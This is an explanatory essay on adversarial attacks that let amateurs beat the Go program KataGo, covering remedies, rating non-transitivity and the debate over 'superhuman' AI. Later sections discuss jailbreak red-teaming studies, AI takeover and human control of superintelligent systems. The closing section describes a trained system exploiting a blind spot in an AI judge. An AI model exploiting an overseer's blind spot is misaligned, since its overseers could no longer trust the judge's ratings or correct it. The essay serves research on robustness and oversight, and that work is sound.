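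The gift attack is a different problem. Wu said the network misses something only two or three moves ahead, so the problem isn't one of timing. He found that the network's outputs in these positions didn't change when he changed the superko rule. The same shape often occurs harmlessly in normal games, so he suspects the network has learned that the shape is safe and ignores the rare case in which the rule matters.

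### Self-play or deep learning

Convolution is no longer the main suspected cause, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely one. A program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore strange positions, because its opponent is equally strong and judges positions the same way. It can learn a method of judging groups that works in all its own games but fails badly on loops.

However, the convolutional network of Ju and colleagues learned from human games rather than self-play, and it still lost most of its games from positions with loops. It was much weaker than KataGo, so some of those losses may have had nothing to do with loops. But large loops are also extremely rare in human games. The networks may handle loops badly because their training games contain almost none, whoever played them.

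A shortage of loops in the training data can't be the whole explanation. In the nine-round experiment, about a tenth of the victims' new training data came from games against cyclic attacks. The victims still failed when the inner group changed shape, whereas a beginner needs to hear the principle only once.

This points to a more general problem with deep learning. If Go networks judge groups by rules of thumb, as Wu suggested in the comments on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, training on more loops can add rules without ever producing a general method.

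Self-play and deep learning could easily both be causes of the weakness. Self-play would explain why loops were missing from the training games, and the way networks learn would explain why adding some loops didn't fix the weakness. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to train similar networks without self-play and then test them against a new adversary.

### Remedies

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any attack that stays the same takes little compute. In the nine-round experiment, each defence took about 31 GPU-days on average. If researchers could produce many varied attacks with a reasonable amount of compute, a program trained against all of them might eventually have no serious weaknesses.

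Finding attacks to train against is slow. One proposed way to avoid this is latent adversarial training, in which the trainer directly disturbs the numbers inside the network until it fails, then trains it to give the right answer despite the disturbance. The trainer doesn't have to search for a sequence of moves that leads to the failure, but the disturbances may not resemble anything a real opponent could cause.

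*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes another way to find failures with less computation. Its method, MADRID, searches for situations in which a program does badly and aims to collect many different ones, without training an adversary. The nine rounds lacked that variety, since each adversary settled on a single style. A position that a program plays badly is easier to find than to reach in a game, so the results would be more useful as training material than as proof of a practical attack.

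Other proposals replace ordinary self-play. In policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the program keeps a population of players. At each step it trains a new player to do as well as possible against a mixture of the existing ones, then adds it to the population. This resembles Brown's fictitious play, and it should reward a specialist that beats the strongest player with a trick. But each step requires something like the adversary training in the nine-round experiment, which took an average of 568 GPU-days per round. Training a population large enough to cover all the variations could take an extremely large amount of computation.

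DeepMind's program DeepNash instead uses a learning method designed to approach a Nash equilibrium. It learned to play Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a far larger game tree than Go's. This suggests that Go's size isn't necessarily an obstacle, but reaching an approximate equilibrium in Stratego doesn't guarantee that the method would produce a robust Go program.

Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the victim keep learning while people play against it. All the published attacks rely on the victim making the same mistake every time. Pelrine might not have won 14 games out of 15 against a program that updated after each loss. But the program would probably still lose the first game, and an attacker with a copy of it could prepare a new attack in private.

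The nine rounds were a small step towards population training, because each victim kept learning from games against all the earlier adversaries. It is unclear whether anyone has since tried the other remedies on full-sized Go.

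## Can the players still be ranked on one scale?

For now, opponents like the cyclic adversary make it hard to say how strong any Go program is. The adversary beats KataGo but loses to Tony Wang, a novice on the research team, whom KataGo would beat. Any ranking of the three by strength contradicts at least one of these outcomes.

### What a ranking requires

Mathematicians call a complete ranking a total order. It has to meet two conditions:

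- Of any two players, one ranks above the other.
- If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C.

Suppose "ranks above" means "usually beats", meaning wins more than half the games. Apart from exact ties, this lets us compare any two players. But the adversary usually beats KataGo and KataGo usually beats Wang, while the adversary doesn't usually beat Wang. So "usually beats" is not a total order.

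Most Go players would rank KataGo first, Wang second and the adversary last. That ranking agrees with two of the three results. It conflicts with the adversary's win rate against KataGo, the only result based on a large number of games.

Elo ratings need more than a consistent order of players. If A beats B in 75% of games and B beats C in 75%, the odds are three to one in each pairing. The Elo formula multiplies these odds and predicts that A beats C in 90% of games. If A actually wins only 80%, the players still have a consistent order, but no set of Elo ratings can reproduce all three results. Real-world games are often like this, according to *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022), which describes them as transitive but not additive. The adversary causes a worse problem because the players no longer have a consistent order.

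### A worked example

Take these win rates:

- The adversary beats KataGo in 97.3% of games. This is the measured result from 1,000 games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits.
- KataGo beats Wang in 99.9% of games. This figure is assumed.
- Wang beats the adversary in 90% of games. This is also assumed, since Wang played it only twice and won both times.

Turning the Elo formula around gives the rating gap that corresponds to a win rate $p$:

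$$\text{gap} = 400 \log_{10} \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The three gaps are about 623, 1,200 and 382 points.

Ratings work like heights above sea level. A walker who returns to the starting point has climbed exactly as much as they have descended, whatever the route. In the same way, if the players have ratings $R_A$, $R_K$ and $R_W$, the gaps must cancel out:

$$(R_A - R_K) + (R_K - R_W) + (R_W - R_A) = 0$$

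Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proved in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that Elo ratings can reproduce a table of win rates exactly if and only if the Elo gaps implied by those win rates sum to zero around every loop of three players. Here the gaps sum to about 2,204.

The problem doesn't depend on the exact assumptions. If Wang beat the adversary only 60% of the time, the total would still be about 1,893.

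A single scale for these players has to be a compromise. A common method, least squares, picks the ratings that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the rating gaps and the gaps in the results. When every pair counts equally, each player's rating is their average gap against everyone in the group, including a gap of zero against themselves. This puts KataGo at 192, the adversary at 80 and Wang at −273.

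KataGo is therefore rated 112 points above the adversary, and the formula gives the adversary a 34% chance of winning. The adversary actually won 97.3% of their games.

### The part that fits and the part that doesn't

Balduzzi and colleagues use a piece of mathematics called the Hodge decomposition to split any such table of results into two parts. For players $i$ and $j$,

$$\text{gap}_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + c_{ij}$$

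where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the least-squares ratings and $c_{ij}$ is whatever they fail to explain. The ratings capture the part of the results that can be ranked. The remainder is cyclic, and each player's remainders average out to zero, so no change to the ratings can absorb them.

| Pairing | Win rate | Gap | Rankable part | Cyclic part | Win rate predicted by the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
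| Adversary against KataGo | 97.3% | 623 | −112 | 735 | 34% |
| KataGo against Wang | 99.9% (assumed) | 1,200 | 465 | 735 | 94% |
| Wang against adversary | 90% (assumed) | 382 | −353 | 735 | 12% |

The scale gives the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The cyclic part is the same size in every row because three players can form only one loop. The cyclic part accounts for about 82% of the sum of the squared gaps.

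Even KataGo's place at the top of this scale depends on the exact win rate we assume for it against Wang. If KataGo wins 99% of those games instead of 99.9%, the adversary ranks 22 points above it. Such a small change in win rate would hardly affect anyone's judgment of whether KataGo is better than a novice.

Rating organisations don't usually fit ratings by least squares. The standard Elo method adjusts ratings after each game, and they settle where each player's predicted number of wins equals the actual number. If the three players met equally often, the adversary would win about 54% of its games, KataGo 51% and Wang 45%. Their ratings would be within 40 points of each other, with the adversary's the highest, so almost every pairing would look like an even contest.

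Loops among Go programs existed before the attack on KataGo. Balduzzi and colleagues examined published results for seven versions of AlphaGo and another program, Zen. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beat a version with a policy network in 70% of games. The policy version beat Zen almost every time, yet Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings fitted to all eight programs again gave the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

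To deal with such cases, the researchers gave each player two more numbers, $x$ and $y$, besides the rating:

$$\text{gap}_{ij} = r_i - r_j + (x_i y_j - y_i x_j)$$

$x$ and $y$ can be read as a player's position on a map. The term in brackets gives player $i$ an advantage over anyone less than half a turn anticlockwise from them, as seen from the centre. If three players are the same distance from the centre and a third of a turn apart, each has the same advantage over the next one anticlockwise, as in rock-paper-scissors. With the right distance, this arrangement reproduces the worked example exactly. In the AlphaGo data, the formula gave the right favourite in all three pairings.

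Larger groups may need more maps. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes a later method that splits results into at most one rankable component and possibly many cyclic ones.

These methods describe a loop well once someone has found it. They would not have revealed KataGo's weakness in advance, because the extra numbers have to be estimated from games, and before 2022 there were no games against an adversary.

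### Ratings depend on who else is playing

Since a rating averages over opponents, it can change when the group of players changes, even if nobody plays any differently. In a group without loops, adding players does no harm. In the worked example, it can turn the ranking upside down:

| Players in the group | Higher-rated | Lead | Adversary's predicted win rate against KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary, KataGo, Wang | KataGo | 112 | 34% |
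| The same, plus a second copy of KataGo | Adversary | 72 | 60% |
| Adversary, KataGo, ten players like Wang | KataGo | 1,214 | 0.1% |

(These figures use the same least-squares method and assume that identical players break even.)

The last group is the closest to a real Go server, which has many people and few copies of KataGo. It also produces the ranking most people would expect, with KataGo on top, the novices far below and the adversary another 198 points below them. But of all the groups, it gives the least accurate prediction of how the adversary does against KataGo.

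This explains how the adversary could rank around 17 kyu on KGS. But its 3.5% win rate against ELF OpenGo, taken alone, would suggest a rating of about 3,820 if ELF OpenGo is rated about 4,395. That is close to the top human's 3,845. Each figure correctly describes how well the adversary does against one sort of opponent.

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a method that couldn't be distorted by adding copies of a player. They proposed Nash averaging, which is based on an imagined game where two captains each choose a player from the group, possibly at random. The method finds the mixture of players that no other choice can beat on average, then scores each player by their average gap against that mixture.

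In the worked example, the unbeatable mixture is 54% adversary, 28% Wang and 17% KataGo. All three players score zero against it, so Nash averaging ranks them equally. A second copy of KataGo would share the 17% with the original. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) also describes Nash averaging as immune to copies, but reports some counter-intuitive effects.

A tie between KataGo and a novice is counter-intuitive. Balduzzi and colleagues got a similar result when they applied Nash averaging to 20 players of Atari video games, most of them programs. The human tied for first place with the best programs because the method gave weight to games that the programs played badly.

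The result also depends on which players are in the group, though not on how many copies of each there are. If we add KataGo's May 2024 network, which should beat all three players in the example, it would take all the weight. If we then add the big adversary, which beat that network 75% of the time at 4,096 visits and presumably also loses to people, there is a new loop and the May 2024 network no longer takes all the weight. No averaging method can account for an opponent that nobody has trained yet.

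### How KataGo got its own rating

KataGo's rating of about 4,500 at 512 visits is estimated through a chain of other programs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this method assumes transitivity, but it also makes the even stronger assumption that the rating gaps between programs add up correctly.

A different chain of comparisons leads to the absurd conclusion that KataGo at 4,096 visits is far weaker than someone who has just finished their first few Go lessons. Based on their games against each other, KataGo rates 623 points below the adversary, which is about 17 kyu.

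The original chain is much more sensible, because all the programs in it were designed to play Go well and none had been trained to beat the next one in the chain. But even chains of ordinary programs can give different ratings for the same program. To estimate the strength of the AlphaZero replica that Timbers and colleagues had attacked, Wang and colleagues compared it with two older programs whose approximate human ranks were known. Using Pachi, they got a rating of either 3,813 or 3,419, depending on how much Pachi searched. Using GnuGo, they got 3,174.

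The highest and lowest estimates of the replica's rating are 639 points apart. If two different players were that far apart, the stronger would be expected to win 97.5% of the time. Much of the disagreement probably comes from uncertain human ranks and from converting between rating systems, so it doesn't measure non-transitivity, but it does show how much error can accumulate over a long chain. The exact size of KataGo's lead over the best humans is therefore uncertain, though the lead is large enough that its superiority in ordinary games isn't in serious doubt.

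### Two stones for Shin, nine from Pelrine

Handicap stones are a much older measure of strength than Elo ratings, but they run into the same problem with KataGo.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. Shin received two stones in each game and won the match 2–1. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, puts that head start at about 17 points.

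| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points |

The time limits also favoured Shin, who had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. It ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report on the opening game. A single RTX 4070 at the 6,500 visits per second quoted earlier would complete about 130,000 visits in 20 seconds, so KataGo was presumably searching far more than it needs to play at a superhuman level.

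Shin's wins look like strong ordinary Go, and the reports show no sign of the cyclic attack. Shin planned to protect the head start and avoid fights. In the second game, Shin chose Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, a complicated opening that used to trouble Go programs, because it settles a large area early and leaves less of the board for a comeback. In the third, Shin secured territory from the start, then built a large framework from the top towards the centre (观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026).

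Shin had little room for error, as the first game shows. KataGo's unexpected early play upset Shin's preparation, and a slight mistake at move 90 led to a fight that Shin lost. Before the match, Shin had beaten KataGo in practice with three stones but never with two.

Three games are too few to determine the right handicap. At 95% confidence, two wins out of three are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. The practice results suggest Shin may need slightly more than two stones for an even contest.

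*'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) calls Shin the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, but notes the handicap. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* wrongly describes Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo at all. Kellin Pelrine had beaten it without a handicap in 2023, and had even beaten JBXKata005 after giving it nine stones.

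In an ordinary game, Shin, the best player in the world, would give handicap stones to Pelrine, an amateur. But if we ignore the differences between the programs and treat the results above as measurements, KataGo is about two stones stronger than Shin, and Pelrine is at least nine stones stronger than KataGo. Pelrine would then be at least eleven stones stronger than Shin.

The two programs were certainly different. JBXKata005 was a custom version of KataGo running on a public server in early 2023. The reports on Shin's match don't identify the network, but any recent one would have been trained on loops for years. Nobody knows whether Pelrine could have beaten the match version, with or without a handicap, so we can't use this comparison to measure how much better one person is than another at exploiting the same program.

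A handicap measures something different in the two cases. The two stones Shin received compensated for KataGo's better moves over a whole game. The nine stones Pelrine gave JBXKata005 put it far ahead, but the result depended on whether it detected that one group was in danger.

### Ratings still work for ordinary games

Elo ratings are still a good guide to who will win when both players, whether people or programs, have learned to play Go well. The worst failures come from opponents that researchers built to exploit one program, and very few players ever meet such an opponent.

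Ratings may predict results very badly when the opponent has chosen its strategy after studying the player, and fitting the ratings to more games of the usual kind won't fix this. KataGo's networks have played an enormous number of rated games against each other, and nothing in those games suggested that a novice-level opponent could win.

Loops also can't include a player that never makes a mistake, because every player in a loop loses more than half its games to another player in it. With komi at 6.5, one colour wins if both sides play perfectly, and a perfect player always wins with that colour. If the players take each colour equally often, a perfect player therefore wins at least half its games against any opponent.

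The existence of perfect play therefore puts a limit on loops in Go, but it doesn't show that any existing program is close to that limit.

### Ranking by exploitability

A player's exploitability is a single number that depends only on how well the most successful possible opponent does against that player. Sorting players by exploitability therefore never produces a loop, though some players may tie.

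A player with lower exploitability doesn't necessarily beat one with higher exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who picks each throw at random with equal probability has an exploitability of 0, and someone who always picks rock has an exploitability of 1, but they break even on average when they play each other.

For real Go programs, researchers know only lower limits, from the most successful attack found so far. If the adversaries played both colours equally often, each limit is twice the win rate minus one. The results at 4,096 visits give:

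| Program | Best known attack wins | Exploitability is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | 97.3% | 0.95 |
| May 2024 network | 75% | 0.50 |
| Final victim after nine rounds of training | 59% | 0.18 |

The final victim loses about two thirds of its games against the 2022 network, but it does far better than that network when each plays its strongest known adversary. This suggests that ranking the two programs by exploitability would reverse their order from head-to-head play.

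The final victim's low figure doesn't prove that it is robust, because a better attack on it may exist. The figures are only lower limits, and nobody can rank players reliably from those alone. The researchers did spend more computation attacking the final victim than the 2022 network, so the low figure isn't simply due to a lack of effort.

Even if we knew each player's exact exploitability, it would be a poor substitute for an ordinary rating, because it depends only on results against the worst possible opponent. Under the assumptions in the worked example, Wang's exploitability is at least 0.998, since KataGo wins 99.9% of their games. The adversary's must also be close to 1, because any competent player should beat it almost every time. The 2022 network's is 0.95 or more, which barely distinguishes it from the other two, even though it is superb against nearly everyone else.

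Ranking the players by how much effort it takes to beat them works better. A beginner loses to any decent player, whereas beating the 2022 network at 4,096 visits took a lot of computation the first time. But that ranking also depends on what attackers have learned. Once Pelrine had studied the adversary's games, he could win without training a network.

### What is left of the spinning top

Czarnecki and colleagues argued that loops in games like Go become rarer towards the top of the skill range. Wang and colleagues point out that, if so, results involving a program as strong as KataGo would be mostly transitive, and they present their adversary as evidence to the contrary.

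The mathematics is untouched, because the theorem about Nash clusters always allowed individual players to lose to individuals in a lower cluster.

The picture of a narrow tip fits less well. In a group containing only KataGo and Wang, KataGo alone forms the top cluster. When the adversary is added, the unbeatable mixture includes all three, so they all belong to the top cluster. Adding one specialist has put a beginner on the same level as a superhuman program. These three players form a loop despite their very different ordinary strengths, whereas the picture of a spinning top suggests looking for loops among players at about the same height.

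KataGo may still be a long way from perfect play, and the top may become narrow somewhere above it. Nobody can test this on a full-sized board, because nobody has a perfect player or a complete set of possible opponents. But defending the theory this way means giving up its most useful part, the hope that today's best programs were already strong enough for self-play to be safe.

A better defence is that the theory describes players who are trying to play well in general. Decent evidence supports this. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) grouped players by Elo rating and found the spinning-top shape, which remained when win rates replaced Elo as the measure of strength. But grouping players by rating averages out the unusual player who can beat one particular opponent, so this method would probably miss an adversary even if the data contained one.

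The spinning top is still a plausible description of ordinary competition. But there is little evidence that, at KataGo's level, it describes every strategy a player might face, and it would have to for us to conclude that self-play had left no easy way to win. The adversary closely resembles the kind of weak strategy that Czarnecki and colleagues themselves warned about.

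## The dispute over "superhuman" and over lessons for other AI, 2023 to 2026

People who agree that KataGo lost to amateurs and weak programs can still disagree about whether it is superhuman. Wang and colleagues call a program superhuman if its estimated rating is higher than the best human's. In February 2023, just after Kellin Pelrine's wins became widely known, a post on LessWrong rejected that usage. A broader argument followed about whether the weaknesses of Go programs are evidence about chatbots, or about future AI far more capable than people.

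### The case that no Go program is superhuman

The post first appeared as *Go has been un-solved*. Its author had assumed that the adversary must be a strong player and that no person could copy it. Both assumptions were wrong, and the author concluded that a program can't be superhuman if strong human players can beat it.

Some readers objected to the title because a game is "solved" only when someone has worked out the result of perfect play, which nobody has done for Go. The author renamed the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*.

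One reader raised the more serious objection that a person had merely carried out a winning strategy found by a training run that used 7–14% as much computation as KataGo's own. The author replied that this was ordinary preparation, and that a chess player who studies Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer, finds a refutation of one of his openings and wins with it has beaten Carlsen.

The reader then asked about a player who had prepared by querying a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times. The author answered that nobody can memorise millions of winning lines, so the computer has to supply an idea simple enough to remember, which the player then applies to new positions. The author added that people would call the idea a strategy if it had come from a human coach.

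The author is right that Pelrine won, since he adapted the attack to different programs and made it work even after giving one of them a nine-stone head start. The reader's point is more relevant to how hard the weakness was to find, because no human is known to have exploited it before the adversary did.

The same reader also suspected that only KataGo had the problem, because the adversary rarely beat other programs. Tony Wang replied for the research team that even a few wins were far too many, since the adversary loses to a weak amateur. To the team's knowledge, this was also the first method that consistently beat top programs running substantial search and did not depend on replaying specific sequences, such as the key moves of a game the program had already lost.

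David Wu added that an adversary trained against the other programs would probably beat them consistently too. The reader withdrew the objection. But Wang, in reply, still called these programs superhuman, meaning stronger than any human in ordinary play.

### Three meanings of the word

By July 2024, the researchers had begun to qualify the word "superhuman". Adam Gleave, who led the research, said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that the team now said "typically superhuman". Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

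Much of the dispute comes from using one word for three different claims:

| What "superhuman" could mean | KataGo in early 2023 | December 2023 network | Networks of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It beats the best people in ordinary games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It beats everyone, however they prepare | No | Not always | Unknown |
| It never loses through a mistake that an ordinary player would avoid | No | No | Unknown |

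KataGo's strength in ordinary games isn't in dispute, since even Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone head start to beat it.

Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, so it could not beat everyone in early 2023. The evidence against the December 2023 network is weaker. Pelrine needed three attempts to beat it at 4,096 visits per move, so it may still win most of its games against a prepared expert. Nobody has published a similar test of the newest networks.

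Every KataGo network that researchers attacked made mistakes that an ordinary player wouldn't make. A program could make such mistakes and still beat every human if nobody could work out how to reach the positions it misjudges.

Stuart Russell, who co-authored the paper on the attack, told the Financial Times that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". Gary Marcus quoted this with approval in *David beats Go-liath*. Marcus had long wondered whether AlphaGo understood Go deeply, and took Pelrine's wins as a reminder that deep learning may fail in new situations.

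That warning is fair, but nearly every game of Go soon reaches a position nobody has seen before, and KataGo plays most of these better than any person. So it can apply what it has learned to new positions, though it fails badly in some.

### Did KataGo learn the concept of a liberty?

The 2023 post was mainly about concepts. Some AI researchers believe that different minds studying the same world will tend to arrive at the same concepts, because those concepts reflect how the world is organised. This is called the natural abstraction hypothesis, and if it is true, people should find it easier to understand how an AI system thinks.

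Go is a good test because its concepts are few and very clear. The post's author had been certain that programs like AlphaGo would learn what liberties and living groups are, and counted KataGo's failure as evidence against the hypothesis.

Wu attributed the error to a faulty method of counting liberties that the network had learned. In ordinary games this method almost always gives the same count as the correct one, so a slight difference in how easy the two are to learn could decide which one a network learns.

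Another participant thought this weakened the hypothesis further, because if a faulty version of a concept is as easy to find as the real one, there is little reason to expect different minds to agree on the real one.

Some evidence also supports the hypothesis. The adversary won with a plan that people can copy and can describe in terms they already use, such as living groups and races to capture. It could instead have won through a long series of slightly odd moves that no person could understand.

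The post described two possibilities. KataGo might have the right concepts apart from one or two bugs that more training would remove, or it might have so many errors that a new adversary could always find another. The post called the second possibility "very worrying". Later experimental results were much closer to the second possibility, since every new attack on a retrained network succeeded at some setting where the network was superhuman.

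In the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, one reader predicted that new training would almost certainly solve the problem and called the result "a curiosity at best". Another asked whether anyone would bet at 1,000 to 1 that 50 researcher-years of work would turn up no further weakness. A team of five found several further weaknesses within about a year.

A participant in the discussion of the 2023 post predicted that KataGo would learn to avoid loops in one corner, lose to loops in another, and forget the first defense while learning the second. New attacks kept working, but in the nine-round experiment the defended networks mostly still stopped the old ones.

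### Why Go should have been an easy case

Tseng and colleagues argue that if researchers can't make a program robust in Go, they will probably find it even harder in open-ended, real-world tasks. They give several reasons why Go should be a favourable case:

- Go programs are far better than people on average, so they have ability to spare.
- An attacker can only place a stone or pass. Someone attacking a chatbot can write almost anything.
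- Go is a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so learning to resist an attack is part of learning to play well. In some other tasks, a system may have to give up some accuracy on normal inputs to become harder to fool.
- The researchers already knew what to defend against. People understand the cyclic attack and can easily explain to a beginner how to stop it.

Gleave said in Scientific American that if researchers couldn't fix the problem in Go, there was little near-term prospect of fixing "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training. Stephen Casper, an MIT computer scientist quoted in the same article, called the study some of the strongest evidence so far that it is hard to make advanced models reliably behave as intended.

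The argument depends on Go being easier in every way that matters, but Go is harder in some ways. A Go program must answer every move, while a chatbot can refuse a request or pass it to a person, and a company can put a separate filter between the chatbot and the user. An attacker in Go also gets well over a hundred moves to prepare a trap, and the program can't end the game without losing it.

Perfect play would be both strong and robust, so in theory a Go program need not lose strength to become robust. But the network that went through nine rounds of attack and defence was about 107 Elo points weaker in ordinary games.

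The Go results therefore don't prove that other systems will be harder to defend, but they do refute the idea that such weaknesses disappear once a system is good enough at its job.

Gleave recalled that before the experiments, about half of those who commented on the project thought it extremely unlikely to find a serious weakness, and about half thought one obviously existed. After seeing the results, Gleave expected larger models and more training to improve robustness less than he had previously thought.

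The team nearly missed the cyclic attack. After patching KataGo against the pass attack, the team considered cancelling the adversary's training run, but let it continue partly because some processors were idle. The adversary started winning a few days later. If the team had stopped the run, it might have concluded that the patched KataGo was robust.

### The attackers' advantages

Critics of these broader lessons point out that the attackers had big advantages, including a frozen copy of KataGo and about a million training games.

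In the discussion of *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*, another LessWrong post from 2023, one participant imagined attacking a human professional the same way. A program would play the professional, travel back in time and play again, millions of times, while a strong amateur studied the games. The participant thought this might reveal a blind spot the professional had never noticed.

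Nobody can run this experiment, so the lack of any known trick against top professionals is only weak evidence that none exists. The post's author replied that people already have strong incentives to find such tricks, and that a professional probably wouldn't fall for one twice. KataGo will keep losing to the same trick until someone retrains it.

Another participant said that the adversary could do something like reading KataGo's mind, but withdrew the claim after someone objected that the adversary had simply trained against a frozen opponent. The original claim was closer to the truth, because the adversary's search ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which no human player can do to an opponent.

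How much these advantages matter for other AI depends on who controls the system. Anyone can download an open-weight language model and test attacks on it in private, as they can with KataGo. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can limit the number of queries, watch for suspicious ones and update the model.

Secrecy is only a partial defence, though, since people have used the cyclic attack to beat FineArt, whose network is secret.

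The critics can also point out that each kind of defence Tseng and colleagues tested increased the computing power needed for an attack. But the amount needed didn't keep rising as KataGo's official networks received more defensive training.

The difficulty of finding an attack also protects a program only until someone finds one. People can then learn the method from game records or videos, so that difficulty is a poor guide to how many people will eventually be able to use the attack.

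### Are more capable models harder to attack?

In Go, getting stronger did not by itself make programs more robust. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained became more vulnerable to the original cyclic adversary as it improved.

There is less evidence from other games. MADRID, the method from *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, could make weaknesses easier to find in programs of any design, but it doesn't show whether stronger players have fewer of them.

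Researchers have compared many more systems in language than in Go. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, including Gleave and Tom Tseng, tested models with between about 8 million and 14 billion parameters. Most of the models had to sort texts into two categories, such as spam and genuine email, while an attacker added text meant to cause a wrong answer.

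Among models not trained against attacks, larger ones were only sometimes more robust. When the task was to recognise positive film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But in the spam task, one model was easier to attack than another despite being more than 50 times as large.

Training against the attacks worked much better. On several tasks, it cut the attackers' success rate from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. But if both sides doubled their computation, the attackers succeeded more often at every model size tested. This advantage shrank as the models grew, so Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually have the advantage if the trend continues.

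The defences had limits similar to those in Go. The models had trained against text added at the end of the input. When attackers placed the text slightly earlier, larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones benefited less or stopped improving. When the text came at the beginning, the protection didn't reliably carry over for models of any size.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of language models, in which an attacker tried to talk a target out of its safety rules. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

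They measured capability with a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. If the attacker scores $a$ and the target scores $t$, both as fractions between 0 and 1, the gap between them is

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The typical success rate $s$, the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt works, then follows

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

For an equally capable attacker and target, this gives a success rate of about 31%. If the attacker scores 50% and the target 73%, the rate falls to about 7.5%. Panfilov and colleagues predict that human testers will also become less effective as models overtake them.

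The attackers in this study were very different from the one in Go, so the two results may not conflict, even though they look like opposites. The language models were general-purpose systems following instructions for persuading a target, whereas researchers had trained the Go adversary specifically against KataGo. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may not capture cases where special training turns a weak model into a much stronger attacker, which is what happened in Go.

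They add that attackers trained against one model often do poorly against newer ones. The original cyclic adversary also did poorly against newer models until researchers trained it further.

Besides capability, heavier safety training probably protected some of the language models. Four early models in Meta's Llama series resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted, but later Llama models lost this advantage. The targets dated from 2025 or earlier, so the formula may not fit the much stronger systems of late 2026.

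Greater capability seems to help language models resist attackers that rely on general ability, but there is much less reason to expect it to protect them from an attacker that has trained on their particular mistakes.

### Can a weaker side beat a far more capable one?

Many arguments about AI risk assume that people would lose a conflict with a far more capable AI. Pelrine's wins over KataGo are a counterexample to the rule that the more capable side always wins, and writers on LessWrong have drawn several conclusions from them.

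*Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy* makes the most reassuring argument. It treats KataGo's inability to recover from a simple trick as some evidence that deep learning lacks something important for human-level general intelligence. If so, making today's systems larger won't be enough to reach it, and dramatic AI takeover scenarios become less likely.

The evidence supports only part of this. KataGo couldn't learn during the games because nobody had set it up to do so, so we can infer little from that about what deep learning can do. Its trouble with new kinds of loops after extensive retraining is better evidence of a real limitation. But this limitation in a Go network is weak evidence about how capable other AI systems can become.

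One participant gave what they described as the usual reply, that an AI doesn't need to be robust against every attack to take over the world. That narrow point is correct. KataGo still beats almost everybody, despite a weakness that a few people can exploit. The post's author answered that the weakness mattered as a sign of what deep learning lacks, not because an AI would need to be robust to take over.

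Others pointed out that people have similar weaknesses. Con artists and cult recruiters exploit predictable mistakes, and some victims fall for manipulation repeatedly. People also lose consistently to chess programs that combine a simple search with a mediocre way of judging positions, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. These examples make it hard to treat an exploitable flaw as proof that a system isn't intelligent or dangerous.

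Another participant hoped that people could use such flaws as a last line of defence to keep control of the first superintelligent systems, which would probably have several.

This is possible, but the Go games give it only limited support:

- People learned the cyclic attack from an adversary that had practised against a copy of KataGo. They might have no copy of a dangerous system, or no time to study it.
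- Pelrine could afford to fail. He needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce one of the attacks on the December 2023 network, and people might get only one attempt against a hostile AI.
- The rules of Go guarantee the weaker player every other move. A more capable opponent outside a game might prevent people from acting at all.
- KataGo didn't look for its own weaknesses. A more general system might find and repair them, or look for weaknesses in people.
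- Anyone else who discovered the flaw, including criminals, could use it too.

The games show that a weaker side can win if it knows a specific weakness and the stronger side doesn't adapt. They give little reason to expect a weaker side to win without that preparation. But anyone who argues that a very capable AI would certainly defeat people needs a reason to think people couldn't prepare this way.

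Huan Zhang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, said in Scientific American that the results might seem to suggest that people will keep important cognitive advantages for some time, but that the more important lesson was how poorly people understand the systems they build.

### An AI overseer with a blind spot

The researchers who developed the Go attack were more worried about AI systems that judge other AI systems. Many plans for controlling advanced AI involve training one system to earn high ratings from another. If the judging system has a blind spot like KataGo's, the system in training could learn to exploit it instead of doing the task well.

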